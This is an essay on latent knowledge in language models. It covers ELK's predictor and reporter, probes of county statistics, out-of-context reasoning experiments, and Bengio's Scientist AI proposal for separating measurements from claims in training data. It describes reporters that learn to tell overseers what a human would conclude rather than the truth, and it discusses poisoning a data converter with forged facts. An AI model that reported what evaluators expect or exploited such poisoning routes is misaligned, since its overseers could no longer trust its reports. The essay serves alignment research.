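DeepMind's program MuZero plays chess, Go and shogi better than any person, but it can't explain why a move is good, because nothing in its training connected its evaluations to language. The model in the 2022 thought experiment about news articles could also have knowledge that isn't connected to its statements, because working out whether an English sentence is true may not help it predict the next token. For example, a model that predicts a weather log well might use its accurate estimate of the average temperature only to predict more lines of the log.

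Researchers who look for truth inside a model may instead find a representation of what a human would say. One method from that year searched a model's hidden states for a feature that, like truth, gives a statement and its negation opposite values. It needed no labels, and it separated true statements from false ones well, even when prompts pushed the model toward false answers. But human opinion mostly follows the same rule, since somebody who believes that human cells have 48 chromosomes will reject the statement that they don't. People knew the answers to the test questions, so a feature that tracked human opinion could have produced the same result.

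One argument for optimism starts with a prompt that lists very hard questions, each with a correct answer that no person knows. If a model has learned enough to answer more of them, and it predicts text well, it should detect that the answers so far were true and continue with correct ones. Computing whether a sentence is true would then help the model predict, even when people can't check the sentence. A model also has little reason to track many similar features, such as what Bill Gates in particular would believe, so researchers might be able to list the few candidates and pick out the one that represents truth.

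Both steps are conjectures. Pretraining also gives a model little practice at the first step, because correct answers that no person knows have to come from instruments or computations, which rarely produce question-and-answer lists in English.

### A predictor and a reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem for a model that learns from sensors, using the example of the guarded diamond from the earlier discussion of cameras. A predictor receives footage of the vault and a planned sequence of actions, and learns to output what the camera will show next. A second component, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the reporter's training answers, but only in cases simple enough for them to be confident.

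Ideally, training produces what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which puts the predictor's internal representation of the vault into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". But training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If a thief has hidden the theft behind a screen, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

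If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 answers about local climates and get 950 right, while the other 50 repeat popular misconceptions. A perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, but a perfect translator with accurate records matches only 950. Training would reward the reporter for repeating people's mistakes in the cases where the records could have corrected them.

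Chatbots have a similar structure. Pretraining on weather logs and league tables produces a predictor, and later training on answers that people wrote or approved produces something like a reporter. If graders think home teams win 60% of matches, they will grade a model that answers 54% lower than one that answers 60%. Graders can look up the right figure only if somebody has published it.

This doesn't show that real models contain human simulators. Christiano and colleagues were looking for any plausible case where a training method would fail, and they assumed for simplicity that both the predictor and the people reason with a Bayesian network.

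### Overdue mortgages in US counties

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) of the Bank of England compared what models write about official statistics with what a linear probe can estimate from the models' hidden states. They used nine statistics for each of 3,142 US counties and nine for each of 1,986 US listed firms, along with smaller sets of European regions. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and recorded the number it wrote. They also trained a probe to estimate the same statistic from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In their main model, Llama 3 8B, this hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

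For counties, the probe was always tested on states that were not in its training set, so it couldn't do well just by learning that counties in Mississippi tend to be poor.

The score was the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. With the models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the probe scored on average 16 percentage points higher than the written answers, and the gap was larger with the smaller models. The gap also depended on how common the statistic was. For population and unemployment, the written answers were as good as the probe's estimates or better, and the model gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For rarer statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probe did much better.

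In the examples that Buckmann and colleagues plotted, the written answers clustered on a few values, except those for population. The probe's estimates did not cluster, but they didn't match the exact figures either.

Some of this clustering may occur because the model has to write a single number. Suppose a model gives "3%" the highest probability for two counties, but gives "4%" a higher probability for one than for the other. It will probably write "3%" for both, so the difference will be present in its probabilities but not in its answers. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that training models not to make things up may also contribute, by making them less able or less inclined to give an educated guess.

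Letting a model reason at length didn't consistently help. Buckmann and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the general model it was built from. The reasoning model used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the general model. It did much better on the three county statistics that the general model found hardest, but on most statistics a probe on the general model was more accurate than either model's written answers. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, the reasoning model put the national average at 3–4% at one point and about 1.8% at another. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

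These results show a gap between hidden states and written answers, but they don't show that the information came from records. A model could learn from local news stories that a county is struggling, without seeing any tables. Official agencies had also published the statistics, so some authors already knew these facts.

### What a probe can work out for itself

A probe trained on correct answers may create an estimate rather than find one already in the model. For example, a list of towns and their latitudes contains no temperatures, but anyone with thermometer readings from 50 of the towns could fit a line and estimate the temperature in the rest. Similarly, the model's hidden state might represent only that a county is rural and poor, and the probe might learn from its training examples what this implies about mortgages.

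Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave deliberately unimpressive examples of successful probes. They were responding to a widely shared finding that a probe could read the map coordinates of places from the hidden states of Meta's Llama 2. They fed data about places, including noisy coordinates and many random numbers, into a small, untrained neural network. A linear probe on this network still recovered a rough world map.

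They also applied principal component analysis, a standard method for summarizing many columns of numbers in a few, to interest rates on US government bonds. The first two summary columns closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, respectively. Economists regularly use this method without thinking that it understands the economy.

However, the untrained network had received the coordinates as input, whereas Llama received only the names of a county and a statistic. Anything else the probe used must have come from Llama's training. So the objection does not undermine the finding that Llama had learned something about each county, but it does cast doubt on the stronger claim that Llama had an estimate of overdue mortgages and failed to write it down.

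In the county data, the probe did better when the prompt named the statistic than when it named only the county. This slightly supports the stronger claim, since the model seems to retrieve or compute information relevant to the particular question. For most of the firm statistics, however, the two prompts worked equally well.

Editing the hidden state would be a more direct test. Researchers did this with Othello-GPT to show that the model used its representation of the board, but Buckmann and colleagues only read the hidden states. They found that a probe trained on 50 examples beat the written answers on nearly all the statistics. Such a small training set limits how complicated a rule the probe could have learned, but it could still have learned one as simple as predicting temperature from latitude.

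They also tested whether they could estimate a statistic without any correct values for it. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states and true values for all the other statistics in a dataset, then tested it on the missing one. It usually did worse than the model's written answers. A version trained on the same statistic in other places, such as unemployment in Britain and Europe to predict unemployment in the US, also usually did worse. A network trained on known facts therefore can't reliably extract unknown ones from the hidden states.

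Adding the model's own written answers for the missing statistic and treating them as correct made the method work much better. The resulting estimates beat the written answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

This partly answers the objection, because nobody had given the network true values for the statistic it was estimating. A likely explanation is that the model's written errors differ from county to county, so fitting a pattern to many answers cancels some of them out. An error that all the answers share would remain, as it would in a vote among authors, so the method helps least with the misconceptions that records would be most useful for correcting.

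(Rank correlation can't detect an error of this kind either. Adding six points to every estimate leaves their order unchanged.)

### Naming a city from its distances

The opposite approach is to choose the data, train a model on it and see what the model can put into words. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave code names to five famous cities and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from other cities. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No example included the hidden city's real name or any other information about it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to each distance.

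When they then asked which city the code name stood for, the model gave the right name, such as Paris for City 50337, 56% of the time. In five-option multiple-choice questions about local food, it also gave 57% of the probability to the right answer, even when the wrong options came from nearby countries.

The other four tasks had the same structure:

| Training data | What the model had to state | Result with GPT-3.5 |
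|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | The definition of each function | Right for most simple functions, often wrong for more complex ones |
| Single flips of four coins | How biased each coin is | Slightly better than the baseline |
| Inputs and outputs of two functions with no names at all | Which two functions they were | Better than the baseline, but usually wrong |
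| Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% of the probability on the right value |

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases like these, in which a model reaches a conclusion by reasoning that doesn't appear in its context. Some of the reasoning may take place during training, as the model finds a compact way to fit the data. A comparison by Treutlein and colleagues supports this. They put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a model without this fine-tuning and didn't let it write out any steps. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on all five tasks and no better than the baseline on three of them. So the fine-tuned model probably hadn't just memorized the distances and worked out the city when asked.

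The coin task is the closest of these tasks to learning home advantage from football results, because each example is weak evidence and the answer is a frequency. Telling with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips. Every model preferred the answer of 80%, whichever coin it had trained on. But the models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and Treutlein and colleagues could use this difference to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. Training had therefore affected the probabilities of the answers, but a user who read only one model's answer could not have told which coin it had trained on.

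The models also exaggerated the bias. After training on a coin with an 80% chance of heads, they gave heads a probability of more than 90%, although 80% would have given the lowest loss. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the model's earlier training as a chatbot may have distorted its probabilities, or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does something OpenAI doesn't disclose. Either way, a chatbot fine-tuned on football results might not give a probability of 54%.

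### Istanbul instead of Ankara

Success varied greatly between facts that seem equally easy. When asked to define the function x − 1, the model was right about 65% of the time, but it never gave the right definition of x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. In another experiment, a model correctly defined x + 883. Treutlein and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and warned that results for single functions are noisy.

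When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned model wrongly answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Imprecision alone does not seem to explain this error. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, not much more than the model's typical error of 283 km on distances, but the model could distinguish London from Paris, which are about equally far apart. It did much worse when one candidate was far better known than the other, as with Paris and a small French town.

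Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to a bias from pretraining, and they chose famous cities to avoid it. The 56% success rate therefore comes from favourable cases. This matters for records in general, because when no author holds a fact, a different answer will often be more common in written text. In this experiment, thousands of measurements pointed to Ankara, but the model still gave the name that people write more often.

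### Pointing to a concept that already exists

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what changes inside a model when it learns such a task. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. With the new weights in a single layer, the model could often identify the function 3x + 2 from examples and had some success identifying a hidden city.

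The new weights pushed the hidden state in almost the same direction whatever the text. Wang and colleagues then replaced the weights with a single trained list of numbers, added to the hidden state wherever the code name appeared, and this worked as well or better.

They propose that the original model already represents concepts such as Tokyo and uses them to answer many kinds of question. In their account, training on distances pushes the code name toward the concept that best fits the data, and the model can then apply everything else it has learned about Tokyo to the code name. A related experiment fits this account well. Models learned to choose safe options without being told that the options were safe, and the words closest to the learned direction included "cautious" and terms for "reduce" in several languages.

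The evidence is less clear for cities and functions, because the learned directions had no obvious meaning and repeating the training produced quite different ones. The fine-tuning method also mattered. When Wang and colleagues added weights to every layer, the model could hardly answer questions about the hidden cities and functions.

If this explanation is right, a model can most easily put what it learned from data into words when it already has a suitable concept. Home advantage should be easy in this respect, because people often write about it and only the percentage is wrong. A regularity in the proteins of an unstudied bacterial family would be much harder, because there may be no existing concept or phrase for training to connect it to.

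### Patterns that a model can continue but not use

A model can also represent a pattern and fail to use it in an answer. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a grid the models were not shown, then gave the models a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. As the list grew, the models' hidden states came to mirror the grid, with neighbouring words getting similar representations.

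The four open models tested could reliably continue the list with a neighbouring word. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, although their hidden states mirrored the grid just as well. Only a few formatting tokens separated the list from the answer.

In a harder test, the models saw examples of a simple rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, they got about 40% right. When Lepori and colleagues put every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models got more than 75%, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Leading reasoning models did better than the open ones but were still unreliable.

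This experiment put the data in the prompt, not the training set, so it doesn't directly test what happens to records in pretraining. But the result makes the comparison with MuZero more plausible. The open models had learned enough about the grid to predict the next item, which is all that next-token prediction rewards, but often couldn't use what they had learned for anything else.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could connect examples of behaviour to facts it had learned in training. They fine-tuned it on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replied in German, Albatross gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that began with vowels. They then started a conversation with replies in one of these styles and asked the model for its name and how it behaved. GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin but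 mostly failed with the other two, and examples of Axolotl's style made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". It was better at describing the behaviour than at giving the name, so recognizing the pattern wasn't always enough to retrieve the matching name.

When a model connects two things, the connection may be wrong. *Generalization or Hallucination?* reports experiments on five language models in which the same mechanism produced both correct and false conclusions. The models associated concepts that occurred together in training, whether or not they were related. A statement that goes beyond the training text could therefore reflect a real relationship or a coincidence, and checking it requires evidence from outside the model.

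### Tests on answers that people already know

These experiments show that a model can turn data into statements, but not reliably. Scale probably helps. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, and today's models are far more capable than either. Evans also notes that recent models are much better than GPT-3 at combining separate facts without writing out the steps. For example, a model may correctly name Camilo José Cela when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. But these facts come from authored text, so the example shows only that models have become better at combining facts, which is one part of the task.

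Nearly all the tests used answers that people already knew, such as Paris, x − 1 or the unemployment rate in a county, because researchers need a known answer to mark the model's reply. This arguably matters little, because training depends only on the text. If no document identifies City 50337 as Paris, the model has to infer it from the distances, whether or not the researchers know the answer.

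That argument is correct but incomplete, because unknown truths tend to differ from these test cases in other ways. The fine-tuning data contained no claim that City 50337 was Rome, whereas thousands of articles may claim that home teams win 60% of matches. The evidence was also unusually concentrated. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples, all with the same code name, while the readings from one river gauge might be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens. Treutlein and colleagues expect that scattered evidence could make learning harder during pretraining, though they add that more varied data might also help.

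A fairer test would be to pretrain small models on text about an invented football league, with tables in which home teams win 54% of matches and articles that put the figure at 60%. Researchers could vary the number of articles, or remove every mention of the percentage. They could then ask each model in plain English how often home teams win, and compare its reply with the probabilities it gives to results in a new table. If those probabilities implied 54% but the model replied 60%, it would have learned the true rate without stating it. None of the experiments above set up this conflict during pretraining, although the Ankara result suggests that models would often give the more popular answer.

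Prompting a model with an unfinished table instead of a question may avoid the popular answer, if the model treats the blank as a measurement rather than as something a person might write there.

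## A proposal to mark measurements apart from claims in training data

Starting a table instead of asking a question only works for questions that fit in a table. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his team at LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, propose a more general method in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Developers would mark measurements apart from claims throughout the training data, so that a user could later put any question in the form reserved for facts. The team calls the design Scientist AI and intends it mainly for safety. They hope to build a system that predicts honestly and has no goals of its own, but most of their argument depends on how the data is marked.

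The central model, called the Predictor, doesn't continue text. It receives a statement y and some context x, and it outputs the probability that y is true. Training aims at the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ stands for the probabilities before any data (the prior) and Dₙ for the n statements in the training set. Conditioning on Dₙ means treating every statement in it as certainly true, which would be a disaster with ordinary web text. The solution is to change what each statement asserts. A Flat Earth Society web page is wrong that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but it is true that the page said so in 2025.

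### Converting a source

Before training, a conversion program would turn each source into statements of two kinds. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with where and when. Factual syntax is for directly measured values, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements. If it is unclear which kind applies, the converter should use a communication act. Communication acts can also represent text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because the statement "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false.

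In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) classifies even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. The measurements behind those claims may still be written in factual syntax, so the converter would have to separate a paper's measurements from its claims.

Factual syntax is also used to write hypotheses, which are hidden statements whose truth the data doesn't give. Whenever the training data contains "S said X", the model has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations of why S said it. A component called the Explainer proposes other explanations, for example that S was repeating an advertisement, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. Requiring "X is true" as an explanation seems sensible because models can't be relied on to generate the right explanation themselves, as Imran and colleagues found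 with GPT-4o.

A user can then ask for the probability that X is true or the probability that a certain kind of person would say X. An ordinary language model gives something like the second probability.

### A doctor's post and a drug trial

Suppose a doctor writes on her blog that a drug gets people over colds faster. A trial gives the drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and 52 and 50 of them, respectively, recover within a week. A converter might produce these statements:

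| Source text | Statement after conversion | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The blog post | "Dr Reed wrote on her blog in March 2024 that the drug speeds recovery" | Communication act |
| The trial's data table | "52 of the 100 treated patients recovered within a week" | Factual syntax |
| The trial paper's conclusion | "The paper stated that the drug shows promise" | Communication act |
| None | "The drug speeds recovery" | Factual syntax, as a hypothesis |

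Suppose the drug either raises the recovery rate from 50% to 65% or does nothing, and that the two are equally likely before any data. Suppose also that doctors write posts like this 60% of the time if the drug works, and still 30% of the time if it doesn't, because most colds go away anyway. The post is then twice as likely if the drug works, so it raises the probability that the drug works from 50% to 67%.

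The trial result is much less likely if the drug works, by a factor of

(0.65/0.50)⁵² × (0.35/0.50)⁴⁸ ≈ 0.031.

The placebo group's results fit both possibilities equally well, so they don't change the odds. The odds that the drug works fall from 2 to about 0.06, a probability of about 6%. The model can still give a high probability to another doctor writing that the drug works.

Even when there is no trial, training on the post changes the probability the model gives the hidden statement. If the model gives the drug a probability p of working, it gives the post a probability of 0.6p + 0.3(1 − p). A larger p makes the post more likely, so training on the post raises p. If doctors wrote such posts equally often whether or not the drug worked, training on the post would not change p.

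More posts can outweigh the trial. Posts from ten independent doctors would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and bring the probability back up to 97%. But if all ten were repeating the manufacturer's leaflet, their posts should count for little more than one. The answer depends heavily on whether the Explainer includes the leaflet among its possible explanations. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio makes the same point about people who say the Earth is flat. However many of them there are, a better explanation is that they belong to a group with a shared false belief.

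### Subjects with almost no measurements

The most serious objection is that the proposal would go untested on most subjects. In the same interview, Bengio says that the data on what people want, and on psychology, history and society, usually contains only communication acts, which often contradict each other. He also conceded in the 2025 talk that little training data will carry factual syntax. Recorded text is at most a few percent of a typical corpus, and a cautious converter would accept only part of that. A model might learn to use the factual form properly for temperatures and program outputs but use it quite differently for the causes of a war.

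The drug example shows how this could happen. A second model might reverse the relationship, expecting doctors to praise the drug 60% of the time if it doesn't work and 30% if it does. Both models give the post a probability of 45%, so without the trial they have the same loss, and the posts don't favour the sensible model. But after reading the post, the sensible model gives the drug a 67% chance of working, while the other gives it 33%.

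A real model seems more likely to treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say X" than to get things exactly backwards. This is a new form of the human simulator from the problem of predictors and reporters.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the hidden statements give the model practice with factual syntax in every subject, including those with no measurements, while trial data, program outputs and proofs train it directly. They assume that, with enough data, the best explanations will mostly involve facts about the world and not just facts about what people say. A single fact about a compound, for example, can explain what many authors write about it. They also assume that the model will understand factual statements as intended, even on subjects where it has seen few of them, because new statements are made of familiar parts. "The drug works" has to be consistent with its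 paraphrases and translations, its consequences, and any related measurements.

They call these assumptions "empirical adequacy premises", which somebody has to test, and say that their framework doesn't prove them.

The reply works fairly well against the backwards model, which would fit the data poorly once they included trials of similar drugs. It works less well against a model that has learned what informed people would say, because a common belief can also explain many statements at once and survive paraphrase and translation. In 1950, textbooks in every language gave the number of human chromosomes as 48. Only a measurement that contradicts common opinion clearly separates what is true from what people believe, and these subjects have few measurements. So the assumptions look weakest for the subjects where the design depends on them most.

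Bengio and colleagues suggest testing some of this by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as a communication act, rewording and translating questions, and trying factual syntax on kinds of statement that the model has seen mainly as communication acts. A stricter test would choose a subject on which popular opinion is wrong, remove every measurement on it from the training data, and then compare the model's factual answers with those measurements.

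When an audience member asked what would be hardest about the programme, Bengio said the meaning of hidden statements might drift. He suggested checking their meanings against those of a normal language model. This would catch strange meanings, but it might miss a drift from "true" to "what people say", since a normal language model is trained on what people say.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that confident mistakes become vanishingly rare as training continues. A confident mistake here means that the Predictor assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior assigns it less than 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior on almost all the questions users ask, and most of the difficulty lies in achieving that. They also accept that the posterior can be wrong if the data or the prior is poor. By "honest" they mean that the answers depend only on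 the evidence and the prior, so an honest answer can still be false.

### Who decides what is verified

The paper lists requirements for the converter but gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments. It allows the converter's designers to give some scientific statements factual status, and its examples show how much this depends on their judgment. One of its verified facts is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which is certainly true but is not an instrument reading, a program output or a proof. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues treat scientific theories as communication acts, so that the model can consider alternatives to the current consensus. If designers label the theories they are sure of as facts, the factual class will contain some authored text, chosen according to the designers' beliefs.

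The trial table is hard to classify too. Somebody measured the recoveries, but the converter has only a typed table. A strict converter would output "the paper reported that 52 patients recovered", which is a communication act. By that standard, very little would qualify as fact except proofs and programs that the developers ran themselves. A lenient converter would accept many more facts, but also the copying errors, invented numbers and selective publication that affect real tables.

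An error in the factual class is much worse than an error in a communication act. If a statement s is in Dₙ, then Pₙ(s) = 1, and no later evidence can lower it. Suppose the converter mistakenly records the doctor's post as the fact "The drug speeds recovery". The probability of that statement rises from 6% to 100%, and the trial result can then be explained only by chance. If two facts in the data contradict each other, Dₙ has a prior probability of zero and the posterior is undefined. A neural network only approximates this calculation, so its probabilities might not become quite so fixed, but it would still be training towards the wrong target.

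Bengio and colleagues assume in their mathematics that only true statements enter the data. They acknowledge in a remark that conversion may introduce rare errors, and recommend checking for suspicious records and having the model withhold answers more readily. Neither measure helps much with a plausible error that passes the checks, because the model will be confident about it.

Careful wording would prevent some of the damage. Theophilus Painter's count of 48 chromosomes was a direct measurement, so a converter in 1950 could have filed "human cells have 48 chromosomes" as a fact. If it had instead filed "Painter counted 48 chromosomes in these preparations", the record would have been true, and the model could later have explained the count by overlapping chromosomes. For the same reason, "the sensor read 31 degrees" is safer than "the air was at 31 degrees". But facts worded this cautiously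 only describe instruments and observers, so the model has to infer everything else.

Deliberate attacks are another risk. The marking should help against false claims on web pages, since a thousand planted posts are evidence only that somebody wrote them. But a forged trial table that got into the factual class would have far more influence than the posts. Bengio said in answer to a question that developers would need to secure the process that collects and labels the data. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the design doesn't rule out attacks on the converter.

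### Learning which source to trust

There is some experimental evidence that models can learn to treat marked sources differently. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless code names and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of text. Definitions linked code names to people, for example xyz to Cleopatra. Separate questions and answers used the code names to give facts about the people, for example that xyz was a queen.

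Each definition began with one of two random strings that marked its source. Definitions with the reliable mark always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the unreliable mark never did. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new code names, some with each mark, without any questions. When they asked about the new people, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable mark. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds, so the model had predicted them equally well but made more use of the reliable kind.

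Ordinary training taught the model that one kind of document was useful for predicting others, even though the loss never compares one document with another. This affected what the model later learned from new documents.

The effect was small, though, and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind a code name, the gap between the two marks was wider, but a mark the model had never seen before did better than the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, but the model may have mainly learned to ignore the unreliable mark. On the same test, the effect appeared with only two of the six possible orders of mark, code name and name, so the exact format of a mark may matter a good deal.

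The researchers also made the marks slightly less dependable, so that 5% of the definitions with the reliable mark were false and 5% of those with the unreliable mark were true. The false definitions with the reliable mark influenced the model's answers more than the true definitions with the unreliable mark, even though questions and answers in the training data contradicted the false definitions. A trusted mark can therefore make errors in the factual class more harmful.

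These experiments don't show that trust carries over to a new subject, because the new definitions concerned different people but the same kind of facts. For Scientist AI, trust in the mark would have to carry over from instrument readings to history or psychology. The final questions also had no mark, whereas users of Scientist AI would put the mark in the question.

### Web addresses as source marks

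Researchers have tried simpler marks in pretraining itself. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put each document's web address before its text for most of the training, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way used 33% less data to do as well on standard tests as one trained normally. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address also made harmful text less likely, and starting with an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to general knowledge questions.

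Also in 2025, Higuchi and colleagues trained models on artificial languages and found that such marks improved results when a prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of document it came from, but worsened them when the prompt was too short. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a related experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which adding a fixed string to the useful documents helped a model answer questions about them.

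A web address identifies a text's publisher but doesn't show whether an instrument or a person determined the words. For example, the climate table and the history section in a Wikipedia article about a city share the same address. These studies therefore show that models can use source marks, but they don't test the distinction that Scientist AI depends on. The proposed experiment with an invented football league could test it if researchers put one mark on the tables and another on the articles, then put the tables' mark in front of their question.

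LawZero could run early tests of this kind without building the whole system. Bengio and colleagues don't want the final Predictor to start from an existing language model, but they say fine-tuning one on converted data could provide evidence about the approach. No public test of factual syntax appears to exist yet. LawZero has published an experimental paper, but it tests whether models can detect noise added to their internal states. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a system that checks the actions of other AI models and blocks those it rates as too likely to cause harm.
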